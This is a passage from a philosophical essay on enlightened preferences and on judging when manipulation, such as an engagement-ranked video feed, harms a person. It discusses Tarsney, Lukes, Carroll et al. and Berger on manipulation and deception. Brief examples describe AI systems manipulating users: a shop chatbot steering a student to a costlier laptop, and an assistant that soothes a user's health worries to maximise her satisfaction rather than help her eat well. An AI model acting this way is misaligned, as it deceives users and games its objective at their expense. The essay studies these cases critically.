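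Carlsmith considers three places to look for the right procedure, and finds problems with each:

- The facts might select it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but a person could learn the same facts in different orders and end up with different values. The facts also don't determine how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with an intuition, or why a cool hour is better for choosing than a hot one.
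- The person's actual attitudes might select it. But she may be torn about which procedure to trust, or may prefer one that would lock in her present mistakes. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should outrank her other wants.
- Her idealised attitudes might select it. This is circular, like choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. We could ask only that a procedure approve of itself, but that is too easy. Someone who brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips could also make him grateful for his enlightenment.

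If nothing else could select a procedure, there would be many idealised versions of Ana and no fact about which of them is authoritative. Carlsmith accepts something like this. He treats the idealised selves as possible advisors and lets the actual person decide which to heed. He thinks that this choice partly creates her values. That seems a sensible way for Ana to approach her own life, but a court or regulator can't do the same, because it has no right to create her values for her.

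### Agreement across procedures

Carlsmith also suggests an answer that an outsider can use. His idealised selves may disagree about many things, but he doubts that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If he did so anyway, practically all of them would consider it a mistake. Similarly, people can be unsure which voting rule is best and still unanimously reject one that makes everybody lose badly.

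We can turn this into a rule by counting one outcome as better for a person than another if she would prefer it under every reasonable procedure. If the procedures disagree, the rule doesn't rank the two outcomes. A commenter on gwern's post similarly suggests that two whole lives are incomparable when some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other.

Suppose that we put Ana through three procedures and that each ranks three kinds of evening as follows.

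| Procedure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated vivid reflection | Cooking videos | Half an hour of clips | Two hours of clips |
| Advice from Ana-Plus | Half an hour of clips | Cooking videos | Two hours of clips |
| A month without the app, then a choice | Half an hour of clips | Two hours of clips | Cooking videos |

The three procedures don't all put the same evening first, so we can't use them to decide how Ana should live. But they all put half an hour of clips above two hours. If, without the app's ranking system, she would have watched for half an hour, we can say that her evenings got worse. If she would have gone on watching cooking videos, the rule doesn't settle the question, because after a month away she finds them duller than even the longest night of clips. Two of the three procedures put cooking videos above two hours of clips, but going by the majority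 is a problem because nobody knows how to count procedures. Reflection for two weeks and reflection for three could be one procedure or two, so anyone who wanted a particular result could get it by splitting the procedures that support it.

The rule's main weakness is the word "reasonable". If we count nearly every procedure as reasonable, including the egoist novel and a blow to the head, no pair of outcomes will pass. But if we admit only procedures whose results we like, we learn nothing new from their agreement. A defensible collection would be chosen before anyone sees the results, and would include procedures favoured by people who disagree about the case. For Ana, it might include one procedure proposed by the company and one by her worried sister.

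Agreement also counts for less when all the procedures share a flaw. If each begins with Ana as she is in July, they could agree because of how the feed changed her. With that reservation, agreement across procedures is the best available answer to the objection that enlightened preferences are indeterminate, though it will leave some real harms unjudged.

### Why correct a preference at all

In "Why Idealize?", David Enoch (2005) asks subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, what entitles them to replace what she wants with what she would want under idealised conditions. Sobel (2009), in "Subjectivism and Idealization", presents this challenge as a dilemma. If subjectivists stick to actual desires, they have a natural reason for their view but get hopeless results, because people badly want things that turn out to do them no good. If they turn to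 idealised desires, the results improve, but the only good reasons for doing so assume that some things are good for people independently of their desires.

Enoch illustrates the problem with a watch. We charge its battery and clean its mechanism because there is a correct time that we want it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in cleaning it. Subjectivists think that desires determine what is good in the same way, so Enoch asks why they think desires need correcting.

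One answer Enoch considers is that idealising gives plausible results. He replies that many theories could do so, and that a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Subjectivists could also follow the philosopher David Lewis and appeal to ordinary practice. When we wonder whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to get right. He concedes that the appeal to practice is stronger if its defender is willing to revise our ordinary understanding of value. Sobel remarks that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Railton and others were willing to do so when they offered their theories.

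Sobel's own answer is that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though she would love it. In a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, the organisers might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and vary the order, so that earlier tastes don't affect her judgement. They can do this without thinking that one flavour is objectively best or knowing which one she will pick. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information in order to get answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that no one can tell what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information a strange way to secure a particular answer. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

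The ice-cream test seems to me the wrong comparison for only part of Ana's problem.

Sobel's reason for idealising applies to whatever she doesn't know about the clips, such as how inaccurate they are or how tired they will leave her. But by July she has a very accurate idea of what watching them is like, and that knowledge doesn't undo a change in her tastes. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who is passionate about a cause and would drop it if she learned that she only wanted to impress her friend Beatrice. Betty may understand the cause perfectly well, but she doesn't know where her passion came from, and Sobel's reason doesn't clearly extend to that kind of ignorance.

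Dale Dorsey (2017) thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how many different jobs it can do. He argues that subjectivism does require us to idealise a person's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Separating the different jobs is useful here even if one rejects his proposal. Idealising Ana's attitudes could mean giving her the facts about the clips, or finding out whether her liking for them fits the rest of what she cares about. A case of manipulation may call for both.

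Eden Lin argues the opposite in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019). On the view he describes, whether something would benefit you depends on the attitudes you would actually have if you got it. You would like the pineapple once you were eating it, so we can say it would be good for you without imagining a better-informed version of you. This handles many of the cases that led philosophers to idealise, but it helps much less with manipulation. Once the feed has changed Ana's preferences, she likes the clips, so on this view they are good for her. A subjectivist who finds that unacceptable has a reason to idealise that the pineapple case doesn't provide, though Enoch would ask whether the reason is still a subjectivist one.

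A judge of harm can largely avoid the dispute by treating Ana's enlightened preferences as evidence of what is good for Ana, without claiming that they make it good. Enoch's watch analogy then supports using them, because it makes sense to correct an instrument that measures something independent of it. But the judge has to accept that the evidence could be wrong, and that someone with a different theory of welfare might overrule it.

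### The man who counts blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that the person would choose with full information and careful thought, so he accepts that counting grass is this man's good.

Objective theorists use the example to argue against the whole approach. If enlightened preferences determine what is good for someone, a life of counting grass is best for this man. They say it plainly isn't, so enlightened preferences don't determine what is good for someone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit strengthens the case by supposing that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics. He isn't missing any information, so more of it wouldn't change his preference.

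Rawls replies that we would be surprised to meet a man who enjoyed only counting grass, and would look for another explanation. Perhaps he acquired an aversion to other people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. Rawls concludes that a sensible plan for the man would centre on grass only if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him. These conditions make the conclusion easier to accept. If we made such a man do mathematics all day instead, he would be miserable, and it is hard to see who would benefit.

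This objection is the most serious of these for judging harm, because comparing only two outcomes does not avoid it. Suppose an app turned a sociable mathematician into the grass-counter, and every reasonable procedure now left him wanting to count. An objective theorist would say that the app had cost him friendship and achievement. Someone who relied on his enlightened preferences would have to say that it had not harmed him, unless she could find a reason to consult his earlier self.

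## From enlightened preferences to a verdict of harm

An enlightened ranking tells us which of two outcomes a person would prefer, but not which two outcomes to compare. The counterfactual account of harm does that, by setting what happened against what would have happened without the process under suspicion. Let U be the person's enlightened ranking, written as numbers that are higher for outcomes she would prefer. Let x₀ be the outcome without the process and x₁ the outcome with it. Then:

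Harm = U(x₀) − U(x₁)

The process harmed her if the result is positive, benefited her if it is negative, and did neither if it is zero.

Suppose that Ana, after vivid reflection, would score the half-year of cooking videos she would otherwise have had at 8, and the half-year of clips at 4. The feed then harmed her by 8 − 4 = 4. Her pleasure in the clips is part of x₁, and without it the clips might have scored 2. But x₁ also includes her lost sleep and whatever she learned about politics, so her contentment alone doesn't show that the feed was harmless.

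The sign of the result depends only on which outcome she ranks higher. The size is meaningful only once we define the scale, which is usually done with gambles. For example, 0 could stand for a very bad half-year, such as one Ana spends in bed with a broken leg. A score of 4 for the half-year of clips then means that the enlightened Ana would consider it exactly as good as a coin toss between the half-year with the broken leg and the half-year of cooking. Few people could make such a precise comparison, but for most purposes the sign is enough.

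Both scores have to come from the same ranking. If we scored the cooking by what Ana wanted in January and the clips by what she wanted in July, both would score well, and the difference between them would not measure harm. Whether the January Ana or the July Ana should do the reflecting is a harder question. Reasonable procedures can also produce different rankings, so a cautious judge would subtract the scores under each procedure and find harm only if every result was positive. For simplicity, we assume here that they all produce the same ranking.

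### Choosing the baseline

The score for x₀ depends on what we imagine in place of the feed. Here are three possibilities, again with invented scores. Ana's actual half-year scores 4 in all three.

| Baseline | Ana's evenings without the feed | U(x₀) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | Television quiz shows that she half enjoys | 5 | 1 |
| A neutral system | Cooking videos from the channels she follows | 8 | 4 |
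| A typical rival | Three hours of similar clips | 2 | −2 |

The feed did Ana considerable harm compared with a neutral system, but it benefited her compared with a typical rival, which would have kept her up even later. Ana and her preferences are the same in every row.

For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate a person's "natural shifts", meaning how her preferences would have changed with no recommender. They also mention a method that lets a designer specify the natural course of the parts of a person's mind that the system should have no incentive to change, such as her moods. Both methods allow for people changing anyway. But life without a recommender can still include attempts to influence her. Television schedulers also want to keep Ana watching, so if she would have spent her evenings watching television, the first row compares one attempt to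 hold her attention with another.

Even a neutral system influences people. If the app showed the newest videos first, Ana would see more of whichever channels posted most often. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is laid out, sometimes argue that deliberate arrangement can't be manipulative because some arrangement is unavoidable, since a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this argument with an example. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones, who is on his way to a job interview, to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. A baseline can therefore count as neutral even though it affects Ana, as long as nobody chose the order of the videos to keep her on the app.

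Which baseline to use depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether to allow the app at all should compare it with no app. An engineer deciding how to rank the clips already knows there will be an app, so she should compare it with the neutral version. If Ana is choosing between the apps on her phone, she needs to compare it with the rival. But the rival is a poor baseline for judging whether the company has done wrong. If every company ranked clips by watch time, none would count as harming its users by this comparison, even if the whole industry got worse every year.

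### When another manipulator would have done the same

In the table we chose the rival as a standard of comparison, but sometimes we have to use it because the rival would in fact have replaced the app. Suppose Ana had two such apps on her phone, and if the first had not drawn her in, the second would have done so by the end of January with much the same clips. Then her half-year without the first app would also have scored 4, so the harm from the first app is 4 − 4 = 0. The second app did nothing to her. By this measure neither app harmed Ana, although she has lost half a year of evenings that she would have preferred. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. It is the standard difficulty for counterfactual accounts of harm.

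We could accept the result. Zero is the right number for a regulator who wants to know whether banning the first app would have helped Ana, because it wouldn't have. The result looks much worse if Ana is asking for compensation, since the first app's defence would be that somebody else was about to mistreat her.

Another response is to fix the baseline in advance, as Richens and colleagues do with their chosen default. We would then compare the feed with a neutral one regardless of what the second app was going to do, and the harm would be 4 again. But the number would no longer reflect what would have happened otherwise, and somebody would have to defend the default.

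Parfit suggests a different answer in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they did. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works well when several apps manipulate Ana at once and any one of them would have been enough. It works less well for a second app that never sent her a clip, because that app would belong to the group merely for what it was going to do. A fixed and defensible default seems better for judging Ana's complaint against the first app, while the plain counterfactual remains the right guide to what a ban would achieve.

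### Power that works by shaping wants

Scholars of politics ran into the same difficulty with contented people. Some had measured power by watching who won open conflicts, and others added the power to keep a grievance off the agenda. Both methods require someone to have a grievance. In *Power* (2005), whose first chapter dates from 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes argues that power can also shape what people want, so that no grievance forms. He asks whether giving others the desires you want them to have isn't "the supreme exercise of power". By his definition, quoted in the blog Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013), A exercises power over B whenever what A does to B goes against B's interests.

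If A has shaped B's wants, they can't show what those interests are, so Lukes appeals to B's real interests, roughly what she would want if she could choose with some independence of A's power. According to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013), one of the main criticisms of Lukes is that this defines interests by hypothetical desires. Every account of enlightened preferences does the same, but Lukes idealises differently from most. He removes an influence on the person, whereas Railton adds facts and better reasoning. Removing the influence addresses the problem more directly when an outsider has changed someone's wants. Ana might know everything about the clips and still want them because of what the feed did, and Lukes would ask what she would want without the feed's influence.

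To find out, he looks for comparable people who were not subject to the power. He relies heavily on a study by the political scientist Matthew Crenson of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against its polluted air in 1949. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, and did nothing until 1962, although the company had hardly needed to speak about the issue. East Chicago thus serves as a baseline for Gary. The inference is fairly safe because nearly everyone prefers not to breathe polluted air, at least if their jobs don't depend on it. It would be shakier for Ana, since people who have not been exposed to a feed want many different things from an evening.

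Lukes's definition also makes harm part of the meaning of power, so someone who shaped another person's wants for that person's own good would not be exercising power. In the later edition he calls the definition a mistake, partly because the powerful can also advance other people's interests.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney wants a standard that researchers could apply by experiment, without having to reconstruct what people free of power would think. He is writing about text generated by AI, but his definitions would fit a salesman equally well. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a choice if someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. These conditions fall short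 of philosophers' ideal ones in four ways:

- The information is only what is public, so whatever the company alone knows stays out.
- She has seen the information but needn't have learned anything from it. Ana could read a careful fact-check of the clips and not believe it.
- She needn't reason well.
- She doesn't have unlimited time or other resources for thinking.

Tarsney leaves these gaps on purpose. Nobody can know what a person would choose under perfect conditions, so a regulator who claimed to be enforcing those choices could easily enforce his own opinions instead.

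On his definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A "statement" can be a sentence or a whole conversation. For example, a student wants to buy a laptop for 300 euros from an online shop, and the shop's chatbot tells him that most professional designers choose the one for 900. He buys the one for 900. If he had read the reviews and thought about it for a weekend, he would have judged the cheaper one better for someone who mainly writes essays. Assuming that the chatbot's reply tends to have this effect, it was manipulative even though it was true.

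A person would "endorse" a choice if, from the semi-ideal position, he thought it rational or otherwise appropriate in his actual circumstances. The choice he would endorse is usually, but not always, the one he would make for himself in that position. For example, an informed student doesn't need to read more reviews, but he may well think that his uninformed self should. Tarsney says that an earlier version of his paper used the better-informed person as a model to copy, and that he changed it to avoid this problem.

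His definition of deception has the same form, with beliefs in place of behaviour. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that burglaries in her street have increased, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 40. A clip that lowers her estimate to 10 is deceptive. A clip that raises it to 90 is also deceptive, because she started 20 points from 40 and ends up 50 points from it.

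The definition of manipulation is close to the harm formula, with the speaker's silence as the baseline and a semi-ideal ranking as U. But a statement need only *tend* to lead people to a worse choice, so it can be manipulative even if the student ignores it and buys the cheap laptop. A pushy salesman waiting in the next shop doesn't excuse the chatbot either, because he doesn't change how its reply affects customers in general. Because the definition concerns choices, it covers a change in someone's wants only when that change affects what she does.

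Tarsney rejects an objective standard, which would judge statements by people's real interests or the moral good, because it would allow, and might even require, conduct most of us would call manipulative. A system trained to make people act well might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise to get them running. One trained to give them justified beliefs might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that they correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. To tell well-meant deceptions from malign ones, somebody would have to decide what is good for people and which beliefs are justified. In practice that would be the developers or the regulators, and the systems would end up promoting their values. A subjective standard leaves the verdict to the person herself. It also has a practical advantage, because Tarsney can propose a test that compares what people choose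 before and after exposure with what they endorse once informed.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that Tarsney's definition of deception ignores the deceiver's internal states. On Berger's definition, an AI strategically deceives someone only if it has states that function like a belief that a claim is false and a desire that the person accept it, and these states produce its behaviour. He argues that definitions based only on effects also include simpler and less dangerous cases. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find the systems most likely to deceive people again in new ways, but it has little bearing on whether the listener is worse off, because a misprinted timetable can make her miss a train just as a lie can.

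### Errors that survive full disclosure

Semi-ideal conditions create their own problem for people who reason badly. Marek plays roulette and believes a colour is due if it hasn't come up for a while. Suppose we show him the published odds, several explanations of why past spins don't affect the next one, and stories of ruined gamblers, then give him a month to think. He is still convinced that red is due after a run of black, and he would endorse betting on it.

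A betting app truthfully tells a gambler that red hasn't come up for nine spins. He mistakenly thinks this makes red more likely, so he doubles his stake. He would endorse this choice under semi-ideal conditions, so the message isn't manipulative by Tarsney's definition, even if the company sends it because it works so well on people who make this mistake.

The definition gives an even odder result when someone helps Marek. A chatbot might spend an evening tossing simulated coins with him until he sees his error, which reading had never made him see, and stops betting on runs. The chatbot would have moved his behaviour away from what he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions so, taken literally, the definition counts this as manipulation. Tarsney could reply that good teaching is part of the information available to humanity, and that Marek should have had it during his month. But then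 the conditions begin to require that Marek actually learn something, a requirement Tarsney deliberately left out.

Railton's advisor, Marek-Plus, does not have this difficulty. He makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends, so he would want Marek to ignore the message. Tarsney would worry about who decides what Marek-Plus would want. He also remarks that paternalism is generally unnecessary where judgements about what is rational or good are uncontroversial, presumably because people then reach those judgements on their own. Marek is an exception because he gets the mathematics of roulette wrong even though hardly anyone disputes it.

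A modest repair would correct only the mistakes in logic and arithmetic that defeat the person's own aims. Marek bets on red because he wants to win money, and the correction would serve that aim. If he told us he expects to lose and pays for the excitement, there would be nothing to correct. The list of mistakes would have to be short and chosen in advance, or it would become a list of opinions the judge dislikes. The repair also loses some of the appeal of semi-ideal conditions, because we would have to infer what the corrected Marek would do rather than observe it.

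### Harm and wrong

People also object to manipulation that leaves its target no worse off, like the nurse's flirtation in Barnhill's case. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and what looks like an infection. Her son Nathaniel gives her good reasons to go to hospital, but she refuses. He knows she would go if her husband, who died years ago, told her to. So Nathaniel waits until she mistakes him for his father, then pretends to be his father and asks her to go, and she agrees.

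If a Mildred who understood the danger would score treatment at 7 and staying at home at 1, the harm is 1 − 7 = −6, a large benefit. Gorin still counts this as manipulation, and the benefit doesn't settle whether Nathaniel wronged his mother. Many people would forgive him but think it better if he had found an honest way to persuade her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. If that view were correct, showing that a nudge benefits people would be enough to answer the charge that it manipulates them.

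Some would deny that manipulating people for their own good benefits them. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. Suppose she engineers a blissful love affair for you when you don't want one, perhaps because you have a big project to finish. The essay defends a "veto power" view, on which love, knowledge and pleasure are good for you only if you are willing to have them. You can also be unwilling to get them in a particular way, as when you are looking for love but don't want your friends to plot the seating at dinner. If this view is right, Amélie has given you nothing of value, however happy you are.

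The harm formula can give a different answer, because it uses what you would want on reflection, not what you are willing to accept now. If you turned down love only because you wrongly assumed it would ruin the project, your enlightened ranking may place the affair higher, in which case Amélie benefited you according to the formula. That seems right, though she was still presumptuous. If you knew all this and still preferred to be left alone, your enlightened ranking would presumably match that preference, and the two views would agree.

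Manipulation may also not change what someone does, either because it fails or because she would have done the same thing anyway. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* distinguishes manipulating someone from behaving manipulatively towards her, which requires only the attempt. If Ana had ignored all the notifications that the app sent to lure her back, the harm would have been close to zero, but the company would have behaved no better. Now suppose that Ana was already going to vote for a limit on rents, but a campaign frightens her with an invented story about evictions and she votes for it out of fear. Her vote and its result are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an account by Massimo Renzo on which someone can manipulate a person into doing what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Ana could fairly complain about the campaign, but she couldn't say that it had made her vote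 worse.

### Accounts that put the fault in the process

To explain complaints like this one, many philosophers look at how an influence works rather than at its results. Some say that manipulation bypasses reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this account, taken literally, covers hypnosis and the more fanciful ideas about subliminal advertising but misses guilt trips, which give the target things to think about. A looser account that includes any non-rational influence would also count graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Tarsney adds that someone who follows trustworthy advice without deliberating has also bypassed her own reasoning, and may be better off for it.

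Gorin gives an example of manipulation in which the target's reasoning stays intact. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them, finds them convincing and kills himself. In Gorin's view, manipulative influence fails to track reasons, but the target need not reason badly. Whether the harm formula counts James's act as harmful depends on what else Jacques would have come to think. If he would have learned on fuller reflection that many people without faith find their lives worth living, and been persuaded, the formula implies that James did him enormous harm. If he would have held to his view that life without God is not worth living through every reasonable procedure, it implies that James did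 him no harm. That seems much less credible than the ordinary judgement that James did something terrible to him.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers Ana's feed but not another of Gorin's cases, in which Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, is competing with Adams for a promotion. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her drinks, praises drunkenness and is open about wanting her to relapse. She relapses after a stressful event and loses the promotion. Adams hid nothing, but a judge who consulted Wilson's enlightened preferences would easily find harm. Secrecy can also be harmless, as when friends plan a surprise party for someone who would love one.

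Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness about reasons fits engagement ranking rather well, because watch time doesn't distinguish a clip that informs Ana from one that merely provokes her. We can also identify carelessness without knowing what Ana would otherwise have done, so an app isn't excused because she would have used another one instead. But the account is little help in judging damage, since a ranking system could be equally careless whether it left Ana with half an hour of accurate political news or two hours of falsehoods.

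Harm can also follow from a faultless process. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child is worse off, even though the persuasion is faultless on any process account.

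El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by its process, such as damage to a person's ability to make her own decisions. The formula can capture some process harm, because U ranks whole outcomes and people care about how they came to want things. If the enlightened Ana would mind that a machine had trained her tastes by trial and error, x₁ gets a lower score, perhaps 3 instead of 4. But if she would not mind, a feed that trained her covertly would get the same score as a friend who openly recommended the same clips, provided her evenings turned out the same. If the feed still did something to her that the friend did not, we need a process account to identify it.

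## Whose reflection counts after the person has been changed

The harm formula uses a single ranking, U, but after six months with the feed, that ranking could come from at least two versions of Ana, the one from January or the one from July. They may still disagree after reflecting, because reflection starts from what a person already cares about. If the feed instilled a taste thoroughly enough, the taste can survive reflection, as it can survive Brandt's therapy, and will then influence the judgment of whether acquiring it was bad for her.

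Here are four rankings Ana might give, with invented scores.

| Whose ranking | Half-year without the feed | Half-year with the feed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana in January | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Ana in July | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Ana reflecting from January | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana reflecting from July | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The two Anas disagree about whether the feed harmed her until they reflect, and then they agree that it did. In July she starts out preferring the clips, but changes her mind after she learns how many of them were misleading, adds up the lost sleep and remembers the dinners she used to cook. We should compare only whether the two Anas' scores are positive or negative, since a point on one Ana's scale may be worth more than a point on the other's.

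Suppose the last pair of scores were 5 and 7 instead, perhaps because the clips turn out to be mostly accurate and the more Ana reads about her city's politicians, the more she values being angry at them. Reflecting from July, she now finds a benefit of 2, while reflecting from January she still finds a harm of 4. Both Anas have the same facts, and neither has made a logical error. They disagree about how much an evening of political anger is worth, and the feed helped cause that disagreement.

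We would expect the original scores if the feed worked mainly through habit and false beliefs, and the altered ones if it changed Ana's values. So the standard is worst at detecting harm from the deepest changes, and a manipulator could pass the test more easily by changing her more deeply. Philosophers and economists have suggested several rules for choosing between the two verdicts.

### The earlier, later and unaffected selves

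The simplest rule is to use Ana's reflection from January, as Sidgwick's formula does when applied before the change. The feed didn't shape her ranking then. January Ana doesn't know what it is like to love the clips, but reflection can at least partly make up for that. More information won't remove the feed's influence from July Ana.

The rule of consulting the earlier self goes wrong when that self was the one with the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that serves the wants its user Charlie has at the outset. Charlie begins by endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. Reflection at the outset might cure Charlie of these patterns, but it might not if they include a settled conviction that he deserves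 to be unhappy. The rule also has to specify how far back to look, because two years ago Ana may have watched nothing but football. Someone who grew up under the influence in question has no earlier adult self to consult.

We usually trust hindsight, which favours the later self. Ana in July has experienced both kinds of evening, and she has to live with the result. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. If we judge by her final view, the assistant helped her, even though she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

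A third candidate, which Lukes would favour, is the Ana who would have existed in July if she had never used the feed. Unlike January Ana, she would have changed in ordinary ways. If a friend would have interested her in the vote on rents by spring, the judge should have that interest. However, nobody can interview this Ana, and other apps might have manipulated her instead. She may also be a poor judge of improvements. Suppose a teacher gives a bored student a lasting love of mathematics. Had they never met, the student might have reflected carefully and still seen no value in mathematics, but it would be odd to conclude that the teacher had done him no good.

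### Preferences with a bad history

We could discard the preferences that came about in the wrong way instead of choosing a self. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options available. Elster contrasts such changes, which happen without the person noticing, with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to change what they want.

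The feed mostly gave Ana a new appetite, but some of her preferences may also have adapted. Suppose her friends stopped inviting her to dinner after she turned them down all spring, and by July she says those dinners were always dull. That opinion lowers her score for the half-year without the feed. If she noticed that she had formed it the week the invitations stopped, she might take it back, and her score might rise from 5 to 8. The altered pair would then be 8 and 7, and the feed would count as harmful under both reflections.

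Some adaptive preferences don't deserve this suspicion. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has also adjusted her wants to her options, perhaps without deciding to. It would be cruel, and I think false, to tell her that chess is therefore not good for her.

Other philosophers look at whether the person could understand how she came to want something. Ben Colburn (2011) objects to subliminal and unconscious methods of changing preferences because they interfere with autonomy. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), his view is that the person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preferences, since she was unaware of the process that caused them. This would rule out manipulation and induced addiction but allow learning and character planning. John Christman, in a 1991 paper on autonomy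 and personal history, asks whether the person resisted a desire as it developed, or would have resisted if she had been paying attention to how it developed. He adds that her reflection must be minimally rational and free from influences that inhibit it.

To apply these tests, we could show Ana a log of the six months, listing the clips the app tried on her, the ones she lingered over and the similar ones it sent next. She might be disgusted and find the appeal gone. She might equally say that everyone gets their tastes from somewhere and that she is glad to have this one. January Ana would very likely have resisted the process if she had seen it coming, but July Ana might not, because she already likes the result. Christman's condition about inhibited reflection doesn't settle which of them to ask, since the feed changed the tastes she relies on when she reflects, without necessarily damaging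 her ability to reflect.

A test of this kind can also remove too much. Many people started drinking coffee to look grown up, or took up a religion because their parents had it. A conscientious person who traces the origins of all her wants may lose confidence in most of them, while a complacent person keeps them all. Discarding a preference can leave a gap in the ranking. If we drop Ana's taste for the clips because it fails the test, her old love of cooking videos doesn't automatically return, and she may have no preference between the two half-years.

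### Preferences about preferences

Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't. That wish is a meta-preference, as is a jealous man's wish to be less jealous. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who find racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. They also put preferences about how preferences are formed in a separate category. For example, someone might be content to lose her taste for meat by reading about farms but furious to lose it through hypnosis.

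This suggests trusting whichever ranking the person herself would rather have. If Ana in July still wishes she were hard to provoke, she has a reason of her own to discount her score of 7 for the clips. The rule also has a practical advantage, because her meta-preferences may be less distorted than her tastes. A system that ranks clips by watch time selects for changes in what Ana watches, but not directly for changes in what she wants to want.

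There is no guarantee of this, though. The feed might also have taught her to be proud of her anger, perhaps because the clips praised viewers who refused to calm down. She would then resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who craves the drug and is pleased to crave it. We could go up another level and ask what she thinks of her pride. Franklin and colleagues treat the desire to be consistent in one's ethics as one such third-order preference. But an influence could change her preferences at any level, and most people have no settled opinion about their second-order preferences.

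Meta-preferences can also be foolish. A man who loves novels may wish he didn't, simply because his father despised them. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference. That seems right, but it means we need some way to weigh one against the other.

They also make the more troubling argument that the requirements defining enlightened preferences, such as full information and enough time to think, are themselves meta-preferences. Most of us may share them, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If the clips persuaded Ana that calm people miss what matters, she could reject the calm fortnight of reflection as a test of what she wants. The two Anas would then disagree about how to test her preferences as well as about the evenings.

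### Giving each self a share

Perhaps no single self should decide. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether it is irrational to give no weight to desires one no longer has. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose using a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

We can try this on the altered scores. Let w be the weight on Ana's reflection from January, which finds a harm of 4, and let 1 − w be the weight on her reflection from July, which finds a harm of −2. Then:

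Harm = 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2

The feed harmed her if w is more than one third. With equal weights the harm is 1.

Choosing w is difficult because even a weighting that seems fair, by how long Ana holds each ranking, gives the company a reason to make the change in her tastes last. Suppose she had her old tastes for five years and the new ones wear off after another five. Each ranking gets a weight of one half, so the feed harmed her. If the new tastes last for twenty years instead, the weight on her January ranking falls to one fifth and the harm becomes −0.8, a small benefit.

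We could avoid this by giving no weight to preferences that exist only because of the influence. Without it, nobody would have had those preferences, so none would have gone unsatisfied. But then we are back to relying on the judgment of the unaffected self, who can't give the mathematics teacher any credit.

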